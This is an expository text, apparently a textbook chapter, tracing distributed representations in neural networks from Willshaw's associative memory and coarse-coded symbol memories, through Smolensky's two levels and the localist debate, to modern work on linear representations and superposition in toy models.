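In 1969, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described the forerunner of this scheme, an associative memory in which input lines cross output lines, with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the network closes the switches where active input lines cross active output lines. All the pairs share the same switches. During recall, an output line turns on only if every active input line reaches it through a closed switch, so a false output appears only if other pairs have closed all the necessary switches. Hinton and colleagues cite Willshaw's 1981 analysis as a study of models like their own.

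### A working memory for letter triples

Both the word-set network and Willshaw's memory store many associations in their connections but retrieve one at a time. A working memory has to keep several items active at once. *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes a network that does this in a single group of coarse-coded units.

Touretzky and Hinton built a network that works as a *production system*, a program made of rules that act on a list of current facts. Each fact is a triple of letters. Under a typical rule, if (F A B) and (F C D) are both in memory, the system adds (G A B) and (P D Q) and deletes (F C D). Touretzky and Hinton wanted to show that connectionist networks can follow explicit rules, and to test coarse coding in a system where several groups of units interact. Earlier work had shown that the code was efficient, but repeated interaction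 might smear the representations until they were useless.

An alphabet of 25 letters gives 25³, or 15,625, possible triples, and the memory usually holds about half a dozen of them at a time. A local code would need one unit for each possible triple, but Touretzky and Hinton used 2,000 units. Each unit has six randomly chosen letters for each of the three positions and responds to any triple made from them, so its receptive field contains 6³, or 216, triples. The chance that a given triple is in a given unit's field is (6/25)³, or about 1.4 per cent, so about 28 units respond to each triple.

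The system stores a triple by turning on all of its units. An observer can check whether a triple is present by finding the percentage of its units that are on. When Touretzky and Hinton stored (F A B) and (F C D), 55 units came on, because each triple had 28 units and the two shared one. Both triples had all their units on, while no other triple had more than about 40 per cent on. The average over all 15,625 triples was 2.7 per cent. A cut-off of 75 per cent easily separated the stored triples from the others.

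Touretzky and Hinton also calculated the saving in bits per unit. In a local code with six triples present, each unit would be on with a probability of about 0.0004 and carry about 0.005 bits. In their memory, a unit is on about 8 per cent of the time. It would carry 0.4 bits if the units were independent, but each triple turns on its units together, so the true figure is about 0.04 bits. This is eight times the figure for the local code, as expected, because the memory holds the same facts in about an eighth of the units.

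The network reads its memory through two more groups of 2,000 units, each linked one to one with the memory units. Units within each group inhibit one another so strongly that only about 28 can stay on, enough to represent one triple. Units that represent the rules support the triples that would satisfy them, so when the activity settles, each group ideally represents one stored triple that fits part of a rule.

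The memory has no fixed number of places. As it fills, more units are on, including, by chance, units belonging to triples that were never stored. With randomly chosen triples, Touretzky and Hinton could store about 20 before an absent triple reached the cut-off of 75 per cent of its units on. The number depended heavily on how similar the triples were. When all of them had the same first two letters, such as (F A A), (F A B) and (F A C), the highest share for any absent triple was already 86 per cent after five had been stored, and 100 per cent after ten. When the triples had no letters in common, it was only 70 per cent after 25.

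This failure, which Touretzky and Hinton call local blurring, affects only part of the memory. Once the memory holds several triples that begin with F A, an observer may be unable to tell whether (F A P) is present, but can still be certain that (G S Q) is absent.

Deleting triples causes the reverse problem, because the system turns off all of a deleted triple's units, including any it shares with triples that should remain. After 24 deletions of random triples, a stored triple still had about 76 per cent of its units on, but just three deletions of very similar triples reduced that share to 49 per cent. The system can prevent this fading by recalling a triple before it becomes too weak and storing it again, which turns all its units back on.

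In small tests these effects did little harm. Touretzky and Hinton report in *Symbols Among the Neurons*, an earlier account of the system, that it ran overnight through more than a thousand rule applications, cycling through six different memory contents, with no sign of deterioration. They had more trouble getting it to choose the right rule. Suppose four rules each require (A A A), which is present, and another triple that is absent, while a fifth rule requires two triples that are both present. Only the fifth rule should apply, but the other four together lend so much support to (A A A) that the network may settle on one of them, or on no valid match. The test shows that several items can share units and still guide a computation, but only for small sets of about six rules and two to six triples at a time.

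### Ghosts and the limits of capacity

Designers of coarse-coded memories had measured capacity only after building them, if at all, and adjusted the settings by trial and error. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, worked out how capacity depends on the number of units. They consider a memory with N on-off units and α possible symbols, where each symbol's pattern is an arbitrary set of units. Storing a symbol turns on its units, and a symbol counts as present only if all of its units are on.

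A *ghost* is a symbol that counts as present although nobody stored it. Suppose symbol A uses units 1 and 2, B uses units 3 and 4, and C uses units 2 and 3. Storing A and B turns on all four units, so C appears as a ghost. In general, nobody can detect a ghost by inspecting the units, because the same units would be on if C had been stored. Whether C is a ghost depends on what has been stored, so it stops being one if someone later stores it.

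Rosenfeld and Touretzky define the capacity k as the largest number of symbols that the memory can hold before the probability of any ghost exceeds a chosen limit P. In the scheme that is easiest to analyse, each unit belongs to each symbol's pattern with the same independent probability s. After k symbols are in memory, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. That unit prevents a particular absent symbol from becoming a ghost if it belongs to the symbol's pattern and is off, which has a probability of s(1 − s)^k. The symbol becomes a ghost only if none of the N units prevents it. Multiplying by the number of symbols gives the approximate probability of a ghost anywhere in the memory:

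P ≈ α[1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N

If s is very small, patterns have few units and easily become ghosts. If s is large, each stored symbol turns on so many units that it creates ghosts. The best value is 1/(k + 1). With this value and a large k, the formula becomes

α ≈ P e^(0.368N/k)

where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Solving for the capacity gives k ≈ 0.368N / ln(α/P).

For the memory of letter triples, N is 2,000 and α is 15,625. If we accept a 1 per cent chance of a ghost, α/P is 1,562,500, and its natural logarithm is about 14.26. The capacity is then 736 divided by 14.26, or about 51 triples. Rosenfeld and Touretzky compared this with the actual memory by running 10,000 trials, in each of which they stored random triples until the first ghost appeared. At the same 1 per cent limit, the memory held 48 triples.

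They attributed the small difference to building the receptive fields from sets of letters instead of choosing 216 triples independently. But pattern size may explain some or all of it. The figure of 51 assumes the best size, about 38 units per triple, and the first formula also gives about 48 when we use the actual average of 28. The measured capacity is much higher than the 20 random triples that Touretzky and Hinton reported because the measurement uses a stricter test of presence. An absent triple counts as a ghost only if all its units are on, not just 75 per cent of them. But under this test, a stored triple would disappear if even one of its units failed.

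In this formula, capacity grows in direct proportion to the number of units, so doubling them to 4,000 would raise it from 51 triples to 103. Capacity depends much less on the number of possible symbols, which enters only through a logarithm, so doubling the 15,625 symbols would lower it by only about two triples. Rosenfeld and Touretzky found much the same relationship in all four schemes they studied.

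| Scheme | Number of possible symbols (α) | Chance of a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns with limited overlap | less than e^(0.367N/k) | none |
| Random patterns of a fixed size | about 0.0086 e^(0.468N/k) | 1 per cent |
| Each unit assigned at random | about P e^(0.368N/k) | P |
| Separate slots with binary codes | e^(0.347N/k) | none |

The scheme with limited overlap avoids ghosts by choosing patterns so that any k of them together never include every unit of another pattern. A computer took several minutes to find suitable patterns for 200 units and a capacity of five, and the time rose exponentially as the permitted overlap increased. Rosenfeld and Touretzky thought this search put too great a burden on the development of a brain. Random patterns need no such search, and giving them all the same number of units works better than assigning each unit independently, because it avoids unusually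 small or large patterns.

The scheme with slots, included for comparison, is not truly distributed. It divides the units into k separate groups and stores one symbol in each as a binary code. Half the units in a slot hold the code, and the other half hold its complement so that no symbol's pattern contains another's. A slot for one of 15,625 triples needs 28 units, since 14 binary digits allow 16,384 codes. The same 2,000 units would therefore make 71 slots, which would hold more triples than the coarse-coded memory and never produce a ghost. However, a symbol has a different pattern in each slot, so the network has to find an empty slot to store a symbol and search every slot to check whether a symbol is present. The coarse-coded memory needs far fewer units than a memory with one unit per triple, but its advantage over slots is that each triple always has the same pattern.

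All these results assume that the number of symbols in memory at one time is much smaller than the number of units, which is much smaller than the number of possible symbols. If a large share of the possible symbols can be present together, one unit per symbol is better. Rosenfeld and Touretzky also compared one large memory with two small ones. When it isn't known which symbols will occur together, the single memory is more efficient, and in their examples it needed 25 to 50 per cent fewer units than the two small ones combined. But if at most k symbols from each of two sets can be present at once, separate memories need fewer units, because a merged memory must allow for more than k symbols from the same set.

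In this analysis, overlap between patterns is only a drawback of using fewer units, because the patterns are unrelated to what the symbols mean. The PDP group's network for English past tenses also used coarse coding, but its overlaps were useful. It represented a word by triples of neighbouring speech sounds. Rosenfeld and Touretzky counted 45,325 possible triples, which the network coded with 460 units. Each unit responded to a combination of phonetic properties, such as a stop consonant, then a voiced consonant or long vowel, then a nasal. The receptive fields varied in size, with one unit covering 108 triples and another 972, which made the capacity hard to calculate. But triples that sounded alike shared units, so the network could apply what it had learned to new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland added noise to the receptive fields to increase the overlap, which improved generalization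 and reduced the training needed.

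## Units or directions: Smolensky's two levels and the localist reply

Touretzky and Hinton's memory for letter triples represented each triple as a pattern over many units. The pattern had a clear meaning, but little can be said about what any single unit meant. We can explain such a network by describing what each unit does or what happens to the patterns. Paul Smolensky, a member of the PDP group, treated the relation between these descriptions as a mathematical problem in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, a chapter in the second of Rumelhart and McClelland's two volumes.

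### One state in two sets of coordinates

Smolensky described the state of a network as a list of unit activations at the neural level and as a list of pattern strengths at the conceptual level, with one pattern for each concept. The two lists give the same point in activation space along different axes. Smolensky asked whether they obey laws of the same form. If they do, a psychologist can build a model with one unit per concept and treat it as an exact higher-level description of a network in which every concept is a pattern.

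The tools for answering this are in Jordan's chapter on linear algebra. A set of vectors is *linearly independent* if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and any n linearly independent vectors form a basis for a space of n dimensions. If we write the patterns as the columns of a table Y, the unit activations v and the pattern strengths v* are related by

v = Yv* and v* = Y⁻¹v

where Y⁻¹, the inverse of Y, undoes what Y does. In Jordan's example, the activations are (2, 1) and the patterns are (1, −1) and (½, 1). The pattern strengths are 1 and 2, because 1 × (1, −1) + 2 × (½, 1) = (2, 1). These patterns are not orthogonal, which a basis does not require. But without orthogonality we need the inverse to find the strengths, because a simple inner product with each pattern gives the wrong answer. For the first pattern it would give ½ instead of 1, even after we allow for the pattern's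 length.

Suppose the network now multiplies its activations by a table of weights W. To find the effect on the pattern strengths, we can convert them to activations, apply W, and convert the result back. These three steps amount to multiplying by a single table:

W* = Y⁻¹WY

Each new pattern strength is therefore a weighted sum of the old ones, just as each new activation is a weighted sum of the old activations. The entries in W* act like connections between patterns.

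For example, in the cat and dog code, the cat pattern is (1, 1) and the dog pattern is (1, −1). Suppose each unit's new activation is twice its own old activation plus the other unit's. If the network starts with a cat of strength 1 and a dog of strength 2, its activations are (3, −1). The first unit's activation becomes 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and the second's becomes 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. The cat's strength is half the sum of the activations, which is now 3, and the dog's is half the difference, which is still 2.

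In pattern coordinates, W* has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It triples the cat pattern and leaves the dog pattern unchanged, which matches the result in unit coordinates but takes less arithmetic. Because the entries off the diagonal are zero, the patterns do not influence each other as the units do. Jordan calls such patterns *eigenvectors*, meaning vectors that the weights lengthen or shorten without turning. With other patterns as the basis, W* would generally have entries off the diagonal, and the patterns would excite or inhibit each other.

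As long as the network is linear, the two descriptions obey the same kind of law. Jordan explains that a linear model's behaviour depends on which vectors are weighted sums of which others, and a change of basis preserves these relationships.

Damage and learning still depend on the units. If the second unit fails, the dog pattern becomes (1, 0), which is half a cat and half a dog. Deleting the dog pattern would instead change both units and leave the cat pattern as it was. Jordan associates one pattern with another using the Hebb rule, which changes each weight by the product of the activations at its two ends. If we associate the cat pattern with itself, all four weights increase by 1. A rabbit at (1, 0) then produces the cat pattern, (1, 1), through these new weights. In a network with one unit for cats and another for rabbits, the rabbit unit would have been off and its outgoing weights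 would not have changed. Apart from a constant factor, the Hebb rule has the same form for units and patterns only when the patterns are orthogonal and equally long.

### What a nonlinearity does to patterns

Let the same two units now apply a ReLU after each multiplication by the weights. The table shows one step from four starting states.

| Starting strengths | Activations before the ReLU | Strengths without the ReLU | Activations after the ReLU | Strengths with the ReLU |
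|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1, dog 0 | (3, 3) | Cat 3, dog 0 | (3, 3) | Cat 3, dog 0 |
| Cat 1, dog 1 | (4, 2) | Cat 3, dog 1 | (4, 2) | Cat 3, dog 1 |
| Cat 0, dog 1 | (1, −1) | Cat 0, dog 1 | (1, 0) | Cat ½, dog ½ |
| Cat 1, dog 5 | (8, −2) | Cat 3, dog 5 | (8, 0) | Cat 4, dog 4 |

In unit coordinates the law is still simple, because each unit takes its weighted sum and removes any negative value. In pattern coordinates it has become complicated. For a cat of strength c and a dog of strength d, neither of them negative, the new strengths are

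3c and d, if d is at most 3c

(3c + d)/2 for both, if d is greater than 3c

The second line applies when the second unit's input, 3c − d, is negative. The cat's new strength then depends on the dog, although W* contains no connection between them. A model with one ReLU unit for cats, one for dogs and the weights W* would get this wrong, because given a dog alone, it would produce a dog of strength 1 and no cat.

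The network also fails Jordan's test for linearity, which requires that the response to two inputs together equal the sum of the responses to each alone. A cat alone gives a cat strength of 3 and a dog alone gives ½, but together they give 3 instead of 3½.

Smolensky answered that the two levels are equivalent in linear networks and that nonlinear units break the equivalence. Useful networks need nonlinear units. Jordan points out that a threshold lets a unit make a decision that other units can act on, which a linear unit can't do. However, the equivalence can fail in only some states. Many nonlinear units behave linearly within a certain range, and there the conceptual description remains exact. In the example, it is exact whenever the dog is at most three times as strong as the cat.

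If the patterns do not have exact laws of their own, a full explanation has to mention the units, which raises the question of what the units mean. *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) treats concepts as patterns over many units whose meanings are finer-grained than concepts. The modeller may not have chosen those meanings, because training does not specify what hidden units represent, as Smolensky noted in *Proper treatment of connectionism*. His later *Symbolic functions from neural computation* places the patterns at a vectorial level between the symbolic and neural levels.

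### The case for meaningful units

Other connectionists, known as localists, thought that concepts should have their own units. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) started from the idea that neurons encode conceptual structure directly. He argued for compact encodings, in which a concept takes up a small group of units rather than a single unit or a large part of the network.

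Small groups of units already provide much of the resistance to damage that people praise in distributed representations. If each concept has ten units of its own and one unit in ten fails at random, the chance that a given concept loses all ten is one in ten billion. A million concepts would need only ten million units, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Since no two concepts share a unit, any number of concepts can be active together without producing the ghosts that limit coarse-coded memories.

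*Local versus Distributed Representations*, a LibreTexts textbook section by the psychologist Michael Dawson, likewise says that distributed representations resist damage because each concept is spread over many processors. It adds that being spread out does not distinguish connectionist representations from those in classical theories, which explain thought as the manipulation of symbols. A mental image, for example, is a classical representation that is also spread out, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the connectionist sense.

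The PDP group's objections to using a single unit for each concept also apply to using a small group of units. If each concept has ten units of its own, the network needs ten unused units for every new concept, and what it learns about chimpanzees does not generalize to gorillas. Letting similar concepts share units would fix this, but the scheme would then be distributed, only with fewer active units per concept.

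The best-known defence of localism came later, in Page's *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (2000). Page objected that fully distributed models had come to dominate the field and that psychologists underestimated the alternative. He counted a model as localist if it has localist representations, even if it also has distributed ones. For example, a reading model may have one layer with a unit for each letter and another with a unit for each word. The word "cat" is then represented both by a pattern over the letter units and by its own word unit. Under this definition, finding distributed patterns in a brain does not refute localism, because single cells in a further layer may stand for the same items.

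Page also proposed a general localist model with many of the properties of fully distributed ones, and Hinton and colleagues had already conceded that the two schemes can be hard to separate. In a reply to commentators, *Sticking to the manifesto* (online 2019), Page claimed that localist models can implement both exemplar models, which store individual examples, and prototype models, which store a typical case. He also claimed that localist models are insensitive to interference and have biologically plausible learning rules. The rabbit example shows how a local scheme avoids interference, but also why it needs some other way to generalize from cats to rabbits.

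Plaut and McClelland, in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected to the localist practice of assigning meanings to units by hand. They argued that a theorist who can assign a unit to any entity has too much freedom for the theory to explain much. They preferred to combine general computational principles with assumptions about a particular domain, and to let the network learn whichever representations work for its task. The result then gives some insight into why a cognitive system is organized as it is. If a network trained this way developed a unit for each word, that would be a finding about the task rather than an assumption made by the model's designer.

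*Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on Page's article, argued that the most important advantage of localist networks is that a theorist can see what they are doing, whereas distributed representations normally resist interpretation and so contribute little to psychology. A network is easy to read when its designer has labelled the units, but those labels contain only what the designer put there. A trained network may have learned something its designer did not know, though someone then has to work out what it is. Page restated his support for localist modelling in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (2016).

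In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that recordings from highly selective brain cells, which respond to very few of the things an experimenter presents, are compatible with localist theories. Such cells are more of a problem for the view that every neuron helps represent nearly everything than for sparse distributed schemes. In a sparse scheme each cell responds to a small fraction of all items, so it would respond to very few of the small sample that an experiment can test.

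To see how large this effect can be, suppose a person recognises 10,000 things and a cell responds to 50 of them. If an experimenter shows pictures of 100 of these things, chosen at random, the cell has about a 61 per cent chance of responding to none and about a 30 per cent chance of responding to exactly one. So among such cells that respond at all, about 77 per cent respond to a single picture and look as if they stand for one thing, although each helps represent fifty. An experimenter therefore can't use a highly selective response to decide between the two theories without also estimating how many untested items would activate the cell.

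Dawson and his colleagues looked for meaning inside trained networks of *value units*, which respond most strongly to one level of input and less to anything above or below it. When they plotted a hidden unit's activations for all the training examples, the values often fell into separate bands, and the examples in a band shared identifiable properties. For example, if a value unit responds most strongly to a total input of 0 and has weights of +1 and −1 from two on-off inputs, the total is 0 when the inputs are both on or both off, and +1 or −1 otherwise. The activations form two bands, and the higher band means that the two inputs match.

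This is good evidence that hidden units can have meanings nobody assigned. It is weaker evidence for localism, because a unit's meaning may not be the concept that interests the psychologist. Hinton's family-tree network also had easily interpreted units, but it still represented each person as a pattern over several of them. Dawson's bands and Hinton's units both fit the idea of microfeatures.

### Privileged bases and polysemantic units

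In modern interpretability, the question has become whether features line up with units, and Elhage and colleagues begin with the same algebra as Jordan. Suppose a language model stores each word as a vector, and we multiply all these vectors by an invertible matrix M. If we also multiply the weights that read them by M⁻¹, the next layer receives the same input as before. The model behaves identically, but each word now has different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect a coordinate of a word vector to mean anything in particular, and researchers have to find meaningful directions another way, such as by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

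An activation function between M and M⁻¹ prevents this substitution, because the effect of a ReLU on a pattern such as the dog's depends on the axes along which it acts. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with an activation function has a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture makes some axes different from other directions. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for these axes, and think that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only when the basis is privileged.

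This fact breaks the equivalence between Smolensky's two levels and gives a reason why features might line up with units. If a feature has its own unit, the unit's nonlinearity can remove weak or negative values of that feature without affecting any other. If cats and dogs each had a unit in the example, the ReLU could never turn part of the dog feature into the cat feature. Researchers have found many units that seem to match features. In image models, these include detectors for cars and for dog heads at particular angles. In language models, some units distinguish between the uses of a word that occurs in several languages, and others help produce particular words as output.

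However, a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will line up with units. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units and so cannot give each feature its own unit. They suggest that the benefit of representing extra features competes with the benefit of aligning features with units, so a network may contain both polysemantic units and units that respond to only one feature.

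But a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. The cat and dog code has only two features in two dimensions, and its patterns are orthogonal, yet both units respond to both animals because the features point between the axes. Elhage and colleagues separate these possibilities with four increasingly strict properties: a representation may be decomposable into features, represent them as directions, do so without superposition, and have directions that line up with the units. They think the first two are widespread and the others hold only sometimes.

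Whether features count as "unrelated", as the definition of polysemantic requires, also depends on which relations an observer recognises. A unit for furriness responds to cats, dogs and rabbits, but nobody would call it polysemantic, because the animals are all obviously furry. Dawson's kind of unit is harder to classify. It responds when two inputs are both on or both off, and an observer who had not thought of matching might list these as two unrelated features. The PDP group expected some microfeatures to have no everyday name, so a unit that looks polysemantic may have one meaning that nobody has yet described. But the units in Touretzky and Hinton's memory responded to random sets of letters, so no better description would have revealed a shared property.

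### How much Smolensky had already stated

In Smolensky's pattern coordinates, an activation vector is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by its strength. If we call the patterns "feature directions", this is the sum that Elhage and colleagues use to describe a linear representation. The PDP volumes therefore already contained the idea that a concept may be a direction with no unit of its own, and that its strength is a coordinate along that direction. They also contained the observation that nonlinear units make their own axes special. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no specific term in the literature on distributed codes for the hypothesis that features are directions, but the mathematics was in Smolensky's chapter 36 years earlier.

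The modern hypothesis nevertheless goes beyond Smolensky's change of basis. We can write any activation vector as a weighted sum of any basis, including n patterns chosen at random, so we learn nothing about how a particular network works from doing so. Smolensky takes the patterns as given and works out what follows. Researchers who say that features are directions are making the testable claim that training produces particular directions, that these correspond to properties of the input, and that later layers use them.

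His method also limits the number of patterns, because the conversion from activations to strengths uses Y⁻¹, which exists only if there are as many patterns as units and the patterns are linearly independent. If there are more patterns than units, the patterns are linearly dependent, and Jordan shows that any weighted sum of them can then be produced by infinitely many sets of weights. In the cat and dog code, a rabbit at (1, 0) has the same activations as half a cat and half a dog, or as half a rabbit with a quarter of each of the others. To conclude that the picture shows a rabbit, an observer needs a further assumption, such as that few animals appear at once. A change of basis doesn't supply that assumption, so it can't by itself recover the features of a network with more features than dimensions.

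## The modern view that features are directions

Modern interpretability researchers assume that features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. With this assumption, they can tell the representation of a rabbit from an equal mix of those for a cat and a dog. They can then claim that a layer of a few thousand units represents far more than a few thousand features, each with its own direction.

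### The hypothesis and its forms

The *linear representation hypothesis* describes an activation vector h as a weighted sum:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here n is the number of features, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a network may need many layers to detect a dog in a photograph. The hypothesis concerns only how the network then represents the result in its activations.

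Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and success with one feature in one model is weak evidence about other features or models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that features are directions is testable only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

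The main theoretical reason to expect features to be directions is that networks consist largely of weighted sums. The next layer can therefore extract a feature stored as a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to decode.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, noticed that this argument combines two claims. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. *Linear accessibility* means that a linear readout can recover each feature's strength from that vector. Suppose the two-unit network represents only cats, at (1, 1), and rabbits, at (1, 0). These directions are 45 degrees apart, but readout weights of (0, 1) for cat and (1, −1) for rabbit recover both strengths exactly. This works because each readout is orthogonal to the other animal's direction, so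 the two feature directions don't have to be orthogonal to each other.

If we add dogs at (1, −1), the activation vector is still an exact sum of three directions, so linear representation holds. But the cat readout gives −1 for a dog, and no other choice of weights recovers all three strengths. Linear accessibility can therefore hold only approximately when there are more features than dimensions.

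A third version of the hypothesis concerns cause and effect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a language model that has just read "The keys on the table". An experimenter can *probe* for a plural subject by fitting a linear readout to the activations, or *steer* the model by adding a vector to them and checking whether "are" becomes more likely than "is" as the next word. A successful probe may detect something that merely accompanies the plural, so only an intervention can establish that the model uses the direction. Kiho Park and colleagues worked out conditions under which probing and steering vectors correspond, but Lee and colleagues note that this theory covers only a network's last layer.

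### From word vectors to a board game

The word arithmetic with "king" and "queen" dates from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues drew attention to such analogies in a language model's word vectors. The arithmetic worked less well in later tests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one that covered more kinds of relation.

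In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to words with several senses. They argued that the vector for a word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and they used sparsity to recover those senses. Their work combined the two assumptions the modern view depends on, that vectors are sums and that each sum has few terms.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test on a small language model trained on records of games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board. They fitted linear probes to find out whether the model's activations contained the state of the board. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. But accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer when probes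 were trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent.

Both results can be true because a disc's colour depends on the product of two other features. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when s × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of s and t reproduces their product, so a linear probe for colour can fail even if the network represents both s and t as directions.

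After the first result, anyone who still held to the hypothesis that features are directions had to predict that some other description of the same board would be linear. There was no guarantee that one existed, but researchers found one. This would be weaker evidence if they could try any number of contrived descriptions until one worked, but "mine" and "yours" are simple and suit the task, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

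Researchers have since found directions that represent the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and whether a statement is true. Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

### A small network that learns superposition

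None of these findings shows that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Nobody knows the complete set of features in a real network, so nobody can count them. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. A strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network first compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions, d:

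h = Wx

The table of weights W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The network then tries to recover the original list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the readout for feature i is the inner product of h with that feature's direction Wᵢ. The network then adds a learned constant bᵢ, called a bias, and applies the ReLU.

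Training reduces the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts. After training, the length of each column shows whether the network has kept the feature (a length near 1) or dropped it (near 0).

The first experiment compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. A version of the network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features and gave them orthogonal directions, whatever the sparsity. The network with the ReLU did the same when there was no sparsity, but as sparsity rose it kept more features, in directions that were not orthogonal. The less important features shared dimensions first, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions. At higher sparsity the more important ones shared too, in more complicated arrangements.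 Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

The simplest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The network can keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, or it can represent both by giving them the directions +1 and −1, so that its single activation is x₁ − x₂. A positive activation then means feature 1 is present, a negative one means feature 2 is present, and the ReLU sets the other feature's output to zero. This encoding fails only when both features are present, because they cancel, and sparse features are rarely present together.

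Suppose the two features are equally important and each is present with probability p. If the network drops feature 2, its best guess for that feature is always the average strength, p/2, and the average error per input is

p/3 − p²/4

With opposite directions and no bias, the average error is

p²/3

The opposite pair therefore has the smaller error whenever p is below 4/7. When p is 0.05, it reduces the error from about 0.016 to 0.0008, but when both features are always present, it raises the error from 0.083 to 0.333. As features become rarer, the error from interference falls much faster than the error from dropping a feature, because interference depends on how often two features occur together, while the error from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to how often that feature occurs.

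Elhage and colleagues found a sharp boundary of this kind, both in their calculations and in trained networks, as they varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. They call it a phase change because the best arrangement switches suddenly from one form to another.

The nonlinearity is just as necessary. Without a ReLU, a negative inner product causes as much error as a positive one, and Elhage and colleagues explain that representing more features than dimensions then never reduces the total error. With a ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present. A negative bias removes small amounts of positive interference, but it also makes every reading somewhat too low.

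These networks only store and recover features. Another experiment trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which takes two hidden units per feature if no features share units. When the features were sparse enough, a network with 40 hidden units learned to compute approximate absolute values for more than 40 of its 100 features. Superposition can therefore support computation as well as storage, at least for a simple function.

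### Five features on a pentagon

When five equally important features share two dimensions and each is present 5 per cent of the time, the network arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Number the features in order around it. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and features that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart. For vectors of length 1, the inner products are therefore

cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809

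Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1. Its readout is 1, its two neighbours' readouts are each 0.309, and the other two are each −0.809. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero but leaves the neighbours at 0.309. A bias of −0.309 lowers the neighbours to zero, so only feature 1 remains. The table gives the final readouts for this case and for two pairs of features.

| Features present | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
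|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the network identifies the right feature, although the bias reduces its strength from 1 to 0.691. Trained networks adjust the lengths of their vectors to compensate. In the second row, each neighbour adds 0.309 to the other's readout, which happens to cancel the bias.

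In the third row, the network's output includes a feature that is absent and omits the two that are present. Features 1 and 3 each reduce the other's readout to 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which the bias pushes below zero. Each also adds 0.309 to the readout for feature 2, which lies between them. A better readout would not help, because the activation vector is identical to that of feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618.

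Of the ten possible pairs, the network reads the five neighbouring pairs correctly and misreads the other five. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often pairs occur. If each feature is present independently 5 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. Only about 1 per cent of all inputs contain exactly two features that are not neighbours. If each feature is present half the time, 81 per cent of inputs contain at least two, and the pentagon is useless. Sparsity makes the inputs that produce serious errors rare, but it does not change the interference between any two directions.

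The pentagon also shows how features can divide up a space. Elhage and colleagues measure each feature's share of a dimension by

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)², which is 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. A feature in an opposite pair has ½. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at such fractions, including ¾ for features arranged as a tetrahedron and ⅔ for those arranged as a triangle. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this neatness was partly peculiar to the toy model.

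### How many features fit

Directions are almost orthogonal when the inner product of every pair is below some small limit. Two dimensions have room for very few such directions, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is harder to determine whether a network can still read the features when several are present.

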